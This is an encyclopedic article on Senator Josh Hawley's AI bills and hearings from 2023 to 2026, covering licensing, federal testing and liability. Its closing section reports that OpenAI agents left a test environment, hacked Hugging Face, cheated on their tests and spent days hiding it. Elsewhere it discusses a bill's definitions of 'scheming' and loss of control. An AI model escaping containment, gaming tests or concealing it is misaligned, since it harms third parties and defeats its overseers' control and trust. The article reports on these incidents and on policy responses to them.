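# Josh Hawley's Senate record on AI risk and accountability

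## The 2023 hearings and the Hawley–Blumenthal framework

Josh Hawley, a Republican, has represented Missouri in the US Senate since January 2019. In 2023 he was ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and since 2025 he has chaired the committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He clashed with large technology companies before he took an interest in AI. As Missouri's attorney general he opened an investigation of Google in 2017, and in the Senate he wrote bills to narrow online platforms' legal immunity. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right, that the AI industry was pursuing a transhumanist project at the expense of working people.

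### How a Senate bill moves

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject, where most bills go no further. A bill normally reaches the full Senate only after a markup, a meeting at which committee members amend it and vote on it. A simple majority can pass a bill on the floor, but ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill without support from both parties seldom passes. The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto.

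Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends in January 2027, and Hawley will need to reintroduce any bill still pending then under a new number. Democrats will take control of both houses at the same time, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Hawley will return to the minority, where he was in 2023, and Democrats will choose the chairs who schedule hearings and markups.

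### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee in 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists Hawley as ranking member, though his office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), described him as co-chair. The two senators planned the series of hearings together. Their first witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI.

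Altman asked for regulation, suggesting mandatory testing and a licensing regime, in which a company needs government permission to develop or release a product. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specifics, Altman said he would create a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and have independent experts audit compliance.

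Altman told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the easiest way to set a licensing threshold would be by the amount of computation used in training, though the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on capability, and gave two impromptu examples of models that would meet it: one that can change a person's beliefs or behavior, and one that can help create novel biological agents. Start-ups and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and that the models of 2023 did not require a licensing agency.

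Montgomery disagreed about the agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk is greatest, rather than for the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed a new regulator, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Marcus went further than Altman. He wanted a Cabinet-level body, and he wanted companies to pass a safety review, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs, before they could release a product to 100 million people.

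Hawley opened by asking whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. He first asked about manipulation, citing a paper by researchers at MIT and Google on language models that, once trained on the media a group consumes, could predict how that group would answer surveys. He asked what a campaign or a foreign government might do with such a tool, and Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. Hawley then turned to the personal data that social media companies hold and how AI might be trained on it to capture each user's attention. Later he listed harms, including lost jobs and lost privacy, and asked the witnesses about the open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Marcus had signed it, but said he cared more about holding back mass deployment. Altman thought audits and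 safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

That led Hawley to propose private lawsuits, an idea that appears in most of his later bills. He allowed that an agency might work, but said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress could create a federal private right of action, which would let injured people sue under a statute themselves without waiting for the government, and could open it to class actions.

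Altman, apparently puzzled, asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. He had a point, since state law on defective products and negligence did not exempt AI companies. Hawley answered that no federal statute guaranteed that a person harmed by generative AI could sue. Marcus objected that the plan would enrich lawyers and work too slowly, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit alone is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

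Marcus's better objection was about the kind of harm. A lawsuit suits a plaintiff with an injury and a defendant to pin it on. If a foreign government pours out billions of pieces of false material before an election, it is hard to say who the plaintiff is. Hawley did not really answer this. (Montgomery, for her part, said a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is already responsible for it, whether or not it used an AI tool.)

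The exchange concerned Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most lawsuits over content supplied by others. Graham gave the example of someone renting a billboard to slander you, where you can sue the slanderer but not the billboard company. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer counts as somebody else's content. Marcus distinguished reproducing content from generating it, and Altman said OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection. Hawley told Altman that Section 230 did not protect him, but Marcus said the point was not settled, and Hawley answered that Congress could easily settle it. Within weeks, he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to do so.

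### The hearings of July and September 2023

The second hearing, on 25 July, brought the more alarming testimony. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a six-month study with biosecurity specialists, which found that AI tools could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He expected that within two or three years they might supply all of it. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he asks for compulsory safety tests before release, some run by outsiders, and says he does not mind whether a new or existing agency is in charge. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, both supported licensing. Russell also proposed compulsory recalls,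 under which a company would have to withdraw a system that broke certain rules until it could show that the system would never break them again. He thought the danger of going out of business would push companies to find out how their systems work.

Hawley was more interested in who owned the companies. He got Amodei to confirm press reports that Google had put about $300 million into Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, though Amodei said Google controlled no board seats. Hawley called AI in the hands of two or three corporations that act like governments the "true nightmare." He also raised a *Wall Street Journal* report on Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and asked how common such arrangements were. He said that day that his priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national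 security.

By the third hearing, on 12 September, the two senators had published their framework, and the witnesses were there to comment on it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised it. He wanted licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, which he compared to driving licences, but said that no single agency could handle everything and that existing regulators would also have to learn to assess AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less enthusiastic. He accepted stricter licensing for high-risk sectors "when necessary", dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, and warned that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits and transparency rules "half measures" that companies reduce to box-checking. He said Congress should regulate how systems are designed and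 ban some uses outright.

In the day's sharpest exchange, recorded in the September volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Hawley pressed Smith on children's use of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He understood it to be open to users from the age of 13, and asked Smith to commit on the spot to a higher limit and real age checks. Smith declined, saying that a 14-year-old might well use a supervised AI mathematics tutor. Hawley reminded him that the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* writer to leave his wife. Smith said that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. This confirmed Hawley's worry that the company would learn from its failures with children as the "guinea pig".

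### What the framework proposed

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act was an outline of principles with five pillars. AGORA's database entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), dates its release to 7 September, while *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, gives 8 September.

The first was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reproduces the wording, which covers developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, and "models used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The senators set no threshold of computation or capability and did not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk". GPT-4 was already on the market, and Altman had said that models of its generation did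 not need a licensing agency.

It is unclear when a company would have needed permission. The law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes a duty to register with the oversight body, whereas DailyAI describes a licence to develop a model. The difference matters because a licence to develop would let the government refuse before training starts, whereas registration would only tell it who is building what. The senators did settle the conditions for a licence. A developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, keep control of its data and report serious incidents, and the oversight body could audit applicants.

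The second pillar, legal accountability, was closest to what Hawley had asked for in May. The oversight body and private citizens could take a company to court when its systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other recognized harms. The law firm Crowell wrote in its commentary *Oversight of AI* that this private right of action could lead to a wave of lawsuits. Congress would also state that Section 230 does not apply to AI.

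Under the third pillar, national security, the government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth, transparency, would make developers disclose a model's training data, limits and accuracy, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark or otherwise mark deepfakes. The fifth, protection for consumers and children, called for human review of consequential decisions made by AI, people's control over their own data, and strict limits on generative AI involving minors.

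The main objection to licensing is that it entrenches large firms. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an application, an audit and a reporting program, but a smaller competitor may not be able to. All sides had acknowledged this in May. Marcus warned of burdens so heavy that "only the big players can do it", Altman named the same danger, and Blumenthal conceded that rules can help "the big guys" get bigger. The objection was strengthened because OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the firms a licence would protect, were among its warmest supporters. But self-interest does not fully explain the support for licensing. Bengio and Russell wanted licences and were not selling a model, while IBM, also a large firm, opposed a new agency.

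The sponsors replied that they would aim the rules at high risks and would not leave enforcement to the agency alone. Blumenthal said in July that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and offered private lawsuits as "one very good check". The framework added conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. The inclusion of a right to sue also explains how Hawley, who had been so sceptical of agencies in May, could endorse one in September.

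The right to sue is a decent answer to the concern about regulatory capture, but a weaker one to the concern that licensing would entrench large companies. It does nothing to make a licence cheaper, and a start-up has more to fear from a large damages award than Google does. A clear threshold below which nobody needs a licence would have protected small developers. Altman had sketched one, but the senators left it unspecified.

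Hawley and Blumenthal may have meant to fill in the framework later. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted reports that it would form the basis of a bill, and Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Kennedy told the September hearing that the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed law and would more likely take baby steps. The framework never became a single bill, and Hawley later pursued its parts separately, including federal testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the protection of minors in the GUARD Act.

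### The China bill

Hawley returned first to the national security pillar, in a much stronger form. He had been moving toward this position since July 2023, when he asked Amodei whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China, and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips. Russell said that if China invaded the next day "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Hawley concluded that the country needed "strategic decoupling" wherever possible in the supply chain. Amodei worried more about American technology ending up in the wrong hands, including through the theft of trained models.

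On 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American technology stocks with a cheap and capable model, Hawley introduced S. 321, the U.S. Congress' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). The framework had proposed limiting exports to adversaries, whereas this bill would ban AI technology imports from China as well as exports to it. It would also bar Americans from joint AI research with Chinese entities of concern and from holding financial interests in them. The Secretary of Commerce would enforce the bill, according to AGORA's summary (2025). Hawley argued in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that any money or data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States.

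In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie warned that the bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead it was meant to protect. This concern applies most strongly to the import ban. DeepSeek had published its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work, for anyone to download. On a plain reading, the ban would stop American researchers from studying them, while researchers in other countries could continue.

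Neither Blumenthal nor any other senator joined Hawley in sponsoring S. 321 (2025), according to LegiScan. As of July 2026, its entry showed no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

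## Mandatory federal testing of advanced AI

On 29 September 2025, two years after releasing their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which addressed its first pillar but dropped the licensing requirement. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), instead proposed a compulsory testing program at the Department of Energy to gather evidence so that Congress could decide later whether to license AI.

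### What the bill would require

The bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Running that many would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. The 2023 framework had no such threshold. This one would exempt most start-ups, but perhaps not all, because the bill's duties also fall on anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. A small firm that downloaded a very large model and retrained it might be subject to the program, and the bill does not say how much retraining is substantial.

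Developers would have to participate in the program and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the program needs. That could include the system's code, its training data, its model weights and details of its design and training. A developer that failed to meet either requirement could not deploy the system, and deploying it means giving anyone outside the company access to it, including by publishing it as open source. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

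A company that trains a model above the threshold and withholds the weights for 30 days after the Department requests them would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $30 million. If it also sold access to the model during those 30 days, it would break the separate ban on deployment, but the bill doesn't make clear whether that would double the minimum to $60 million. Refusing for a full year would cost at least $365 million. A rich enough company might pay, and the bill contains no other penalty, such as a compulsory recall.

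The Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. The program would offer "standardized and classified testing", including attacks by red teams, specialists who try to make a system misbehave. These teams would have skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found, and the Department would recommend ways to contain them.

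The tests are meant to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, this includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving the people who design or operate the system), and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Attempts at any of these also count. Some definitions are very loose. Loss of control includes operating "beyond the scope intended", which could describe many ordinary software bugs, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could test one model for its effect on the labor market.

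Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The program would also draw up options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Artificial superintelligence here roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape their control. The Department could only propose nationalization, which would require an act of Congress. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

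### Taking part or passing

Summaries of the bill differ on whether a system would have to pass its tests before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* says a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* also describes "testing and approval before deployment". The press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), mentions only a duty to submit information before release.

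The press release is closer to the bill's text. A developer may deploy its system as long as it is participating in the program and has supplied what the Secretary requested. The bill sets no passing score and lists no safety criteria. It does not let the Secretary block a release because of a bad result, even a finding that the model would help terrorists build a weapon.

The Department might still be able to hold up a release. The bill never defines "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so officials could decide that a developer has not participated until the final report is done, or could keep requesting more material. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason. The bill's text does not create a veto, but his quote is a fair warning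 about delay. The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly found that the bill gives the Department no regulatory power, but called compulsory disclosure backed by fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The sponsors presumably want that, since their bill would order the Department to recommend licensing requirements.

### Arguments over the bill

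In support of the bill, Blumenthal argued that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, and that a federal body should watch for such products. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could supersede human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. The bill also reasonably answers Kennedy's 2023 complaint that the Senate was not ready to write a well-designed law, because the bill would have the government collect facts first.

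Reason objected that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of keeping the American lead in AI, but it did not estimate the cost. Because of the threshold, most of that cost would fall on companies that can afford enormous training runs, so delay is probably the larger worry for them.

A threshold like this has to change as algorithms improve, as Altman noted in 2023. Otherwise, a model below it will be able to do what once took a model above it. The sponsors knew this and would have the Department propose oversight that allows for gains in "algorithmic efficiency". But the Secretary could change the definition only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the new one, which in practice means passing another bill through both houses. That protects companies from an overreaching official, but it could also leave the threshold outdated for years.

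One advantage of using computation as the measure is that a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Congress could add dangerous capabilities as a second trigger to cover efficient models that fall below the computation threshold, but someone would then have to test those models to find out whether the law applied to them.

Critics also questioned placing the program in the Energy Department. Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, examined the same provisions in a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). The foundation preferred the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government unit that already tests models by agreement with their developers and works with the national laboratories. It also pointed out that Blackburn's draft gave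 the Energy Department 90 days and no new money. Hawley's bill, S. 2938, doesn't provide new money either.

The Department of Energy has a stronger claim to run the testing than the think tank suggests. It manages the nuclear arsenal, so it is used to classified work, while the existing center belongs to a standards agency that has no power to compel anyone. Much of the think tank's argument about which agency should run the testing depends on its view that testing should stay voluntary. Its objection about the lack of money is harder to answer, because an understaffed program would have to choose between delaying releases and testing badly.

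The same critics warned that every extra copy of a model's weights gives spies another target, since the results of billions of dollars of research can fit on a thumb drive. The Foundation for American Innovation counted 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. It added that Russian intelligence got into the Department's business networks in 2020, and that foreign hackers breached a plant making nuclear weapons parts in July 2025.

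This is a strong objection to storing weights on government computers, but the bill does not always require that. Developers must supply materials "on request", and the Secretary could choose to run most tests on a company's own machines. Testers sometimes need the weights, for example to find out how easily someone could retrain a model to drop its safeguards. The bill's main weakness is that it has no rules for how the Department would store weights, who could see them, or when it would have to delete them. Congress could add such rules without weakening the tests.

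Even good tests before release will miss some failures, because users find new ways around a model's safeguards and connect it to tools the testers never tried. Under S. 2938, the duty to participate continues after release, so the Secretary could keep requesting information about a model already on the market. The bill defines adverse incidents at length but does not require developers to report them. The 2023 framework would have required licence holders to report such incidents.

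Some failures also happen before release. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to complain of loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They wanted more examination of models before companies use them internally or sell them. S. 2938 partly addresses this. Its ban on deployment covers only access from outside the company, but its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the Department could become involved long before a launch.

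### State laws, jobs and the Blackburn draft

S. 2938 has no clause preempting (overriding) state law, so states could continue to write their own AI rules. Hawley defended their right to do so in 2025, when he publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (*Technology states fight Trump's AI push*, 2025), so the vote is poor evidence of his influence. That November, he was again among the Republicans who objected when House leaders considered blocking state AI laws through the annual defense bill.

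Blackburn had also criticized attempts to limit state laws without a federal law to replace them. On 18 March 2026 she proposed a federal law in a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, which she named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes it as an attempt to meet Trump's call for a national standard in place of state regulation. The draft, published as the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, repeats the testing provisions of S. 2938 almost word for word, including the daily fine and the seven-year limit. It also includes Hawley's bills on liability and on chatbots for minors.

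Blackburn's draft was the most ambitious proposal yet to include Hawley's ideas, and it combined them with a national standard that would displace state rules. Despite its name, the draft did not align with the White House's position. Two days after Blackburn released it, the administration published its own framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Foundation for American Innovation thought the draft and the framework were in significant tension.

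Blackburn became a co-sponsor of S. 2938 on 19 March 2026, according to GovInfo's official index, *BLACKBURN, MARSHA (a Senator from Tennessee)*. Trackers give different totals because some predate her co-sponsorship. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* correctly showed one co-sponsor, a Democrat, in November 2025. By June 2026 there were two, Blumenthal and Blackburn.

On the same day, she co-sponsored S. 3108, a bill by Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would require reports on AI's effects on jobs. Such reports are a more practical way to learn about the labor market than laboratory tests of a model. Blackburn's draft includes a similar scheme in detail. Every quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many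 vacancies they had decided not to fill. The Department would publish the figures and could extend the requirement to large private companies. A company that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anyone could sue to enforce the requirement, but the money would go to the Treasury.

The figures would depend on how companies explain their own decisions. A layoff counts if AI caused it "in whole or in part". A company that cuts staff after a bad year may credit AI because that sounds better, while one that fears a backlash may blame the economy. Even so, rough numbers from thousands of employers, broken down by industry, would probably be more useful than voluntary announcements from a few companies.

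### The push for a vote in September 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents (systems that act with little human direction) had hacked public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of existential risk the week before. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

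Senators didn't expect much either. When the Associated Press canvassed Congress that week, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the business still unfinished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Stanciuc (2026) reports the exchange in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* and finds it unusual that the industry was asking for rules. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all just said that AI development should slow down.

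S. 2938 also faced a competing bill, which John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose Commerce Committee had held S. 2938 since the day Hawley introduced it. The negotiators had published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gives an outline that Reuters got from people close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests.

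The Republican leadership's draft contained the veto that critics had wrongly said was in Hawley's bill. For someone worried mainly about a catastrophic model, the veto makes the draft stronger than Hawley's bill, provided the government uses it. States that already regulate AI would lose more under the draft, but how much would depend on wording that nobody outside the talks had seen. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September rejected such a trade and wanted binding federal standards that states could exceed.

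The talks soon stalled. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether they could do so before the election. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked Warner's attempt to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent.

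The White House chose a voluntary approach. It already had a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and in August 2026 Warner and four other Democrats criticized that review's standards as opaque (Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 29 September, exactly a year after Hawley introduced S. 2938, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

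The accord is already in place, and its auditors could be at work within weeks, while S. 2938 would need 90 days after enactment to set up its program. But the companies hire the auditors, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment owes no statutory fine. Under S. 2938, the testers would work for the government or under its program, and could demand model weights. Hawley was not satisfied with the accord. The day after it was signed, he used a Senate hearing to call for new AI regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes that position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

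In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the referral to the Commerce Committee as the latest action on S. 2938. The bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote in September, and there is no sign of a markup or a floor vote since then. Unless Congress passes the bill in the few weeks left in its term, Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce it in January. Cruz will no longer be the chairman who decides whether it gets a markup, but Trump will still be able to veto it.

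## Liability for harm caused by AI

While the testing bill sat in committee, Hawley kept pressing the idea he had raised with Altman in May 2023, that people harmed by AI should be able to sue. He has backed four bills on the subject, which differ mainly in what a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker took every precaution. Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, often proof that the defendant acted knowingly or on purpose.

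### The 2023 bill on Section 230

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have stopped online services from using Section 230 as a defense against civil claims or criminal charges over conduct that involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. The bill would not have created a new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have had to prove every part of a claim under some other law, such as state law on defamation or defective products.

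The wording covered more than chatbots. If a social network used generative AI to summarize a user's defamatory post, it might have lost its protection in a lawsuit over the post as well as the summary. Congress could have avoided this by limiting the wording to AI-generated material.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

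### Personal data and copyrighted work

In July 2025 Hawley's crime subcommittee held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted books and other works as training data. The novelist David Baldacci was among the witnesses. Hawley accused the companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", Townhall reported. But weeks earlier, two federal judges in California had ruled that Anthropic and Meta made fair use of the books at issue by training models on them, although one judge held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies.

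Days after the hearing, on 21 July, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2367, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). The bill would let individuals sue anyone who collected, used, sold or otherwise exploited their data without "express, prior consent", and anyone who helped. The press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, presents the bill as both a ban on training AI on copyrighted works and a privacy measure.

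Plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, intent or any financial loss. They could recover their actual damages, three times the defendant's profits from their data, or $1,000, whichever was greatest, and could also seek punitive damages. If a company trained a model on the work of a million people without asking them, it would owe at least $1 billion.

The only defense in the bill is consent, which it makes hard to obtain. A company could not demand consent as a condition of using a product that does not need the data. It would have to name every third party that would receive the data, and a link to a privacy policy would not count. The bill would void agreements to use private arbitration or to give up class actions. States could offer stronger protection.

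The bill contains no fair-use exception, so it could make companies pay for training that copyright law allows. On a plain reading, it also excludes many copyright owners, because only an "individual" can sue and the rights often belong to publishers and record labels. Despite its title, the bill does not limit liability to AI companies. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* listed the referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action.

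### AI as a product

Hawley next joined Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, in a bill based on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay when defective products hurt people. Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), on 29 September 2025, the same day Hawley introduced the testing bill. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car if it injures their child, and asked why AI should be different.

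The bill would make a developer liable on any of four grounds:

- It was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in giving instructions or warnings.
- It made an explicit promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- It sold or distributed the system in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous, even when people used or misused it in ways the developer could foresee.

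The last ground is strict liability. On all four, the claimant must show that the fault or defect probably caused the harm.

To prove a defective design, the claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable alternative that reduced the risk. For instance, the maker of a chatbot might have programmed it to stop role-playing when a user mentions suicide. The drafting is muddled because it ties this requirement to careless design but describes it in the language of strict liability. A court would have to decide whether the requirement applies to both. If it applied only to carelessness, strict liability would be much easier to prove.

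Under the bill, a developer would not have to warn people about an obvious danger, but courts would presume that no danger is obvious to a user under 18.

Businesses that use another company's AI, which the bill calls deployers, would mostly be protected from liability. A clinic that licensed a chatbot would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. But if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the clinic could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money.

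The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. Individuals would have to sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could enact stronger protections.

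Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists endorsements from child-safety groups, the AI company Bria and the American Association for Justice. The association represents trial lawyers, who would earn fees from the new lawsuits. Blackburn copied the bill into her 2026 draft, but there is no sign that the Judiciary Committee has acted on the original.

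### The Hugging Face incident and the "Rogue AI" hearing

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). By 11 September Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) describes the investigation as only a start.

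On 30 September he held a hearing on the subject in the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which he also chairs (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it received the invitation five days before the hearing and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

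Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the most detailed account. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, and that the hacking was "just an offshoot" of that effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

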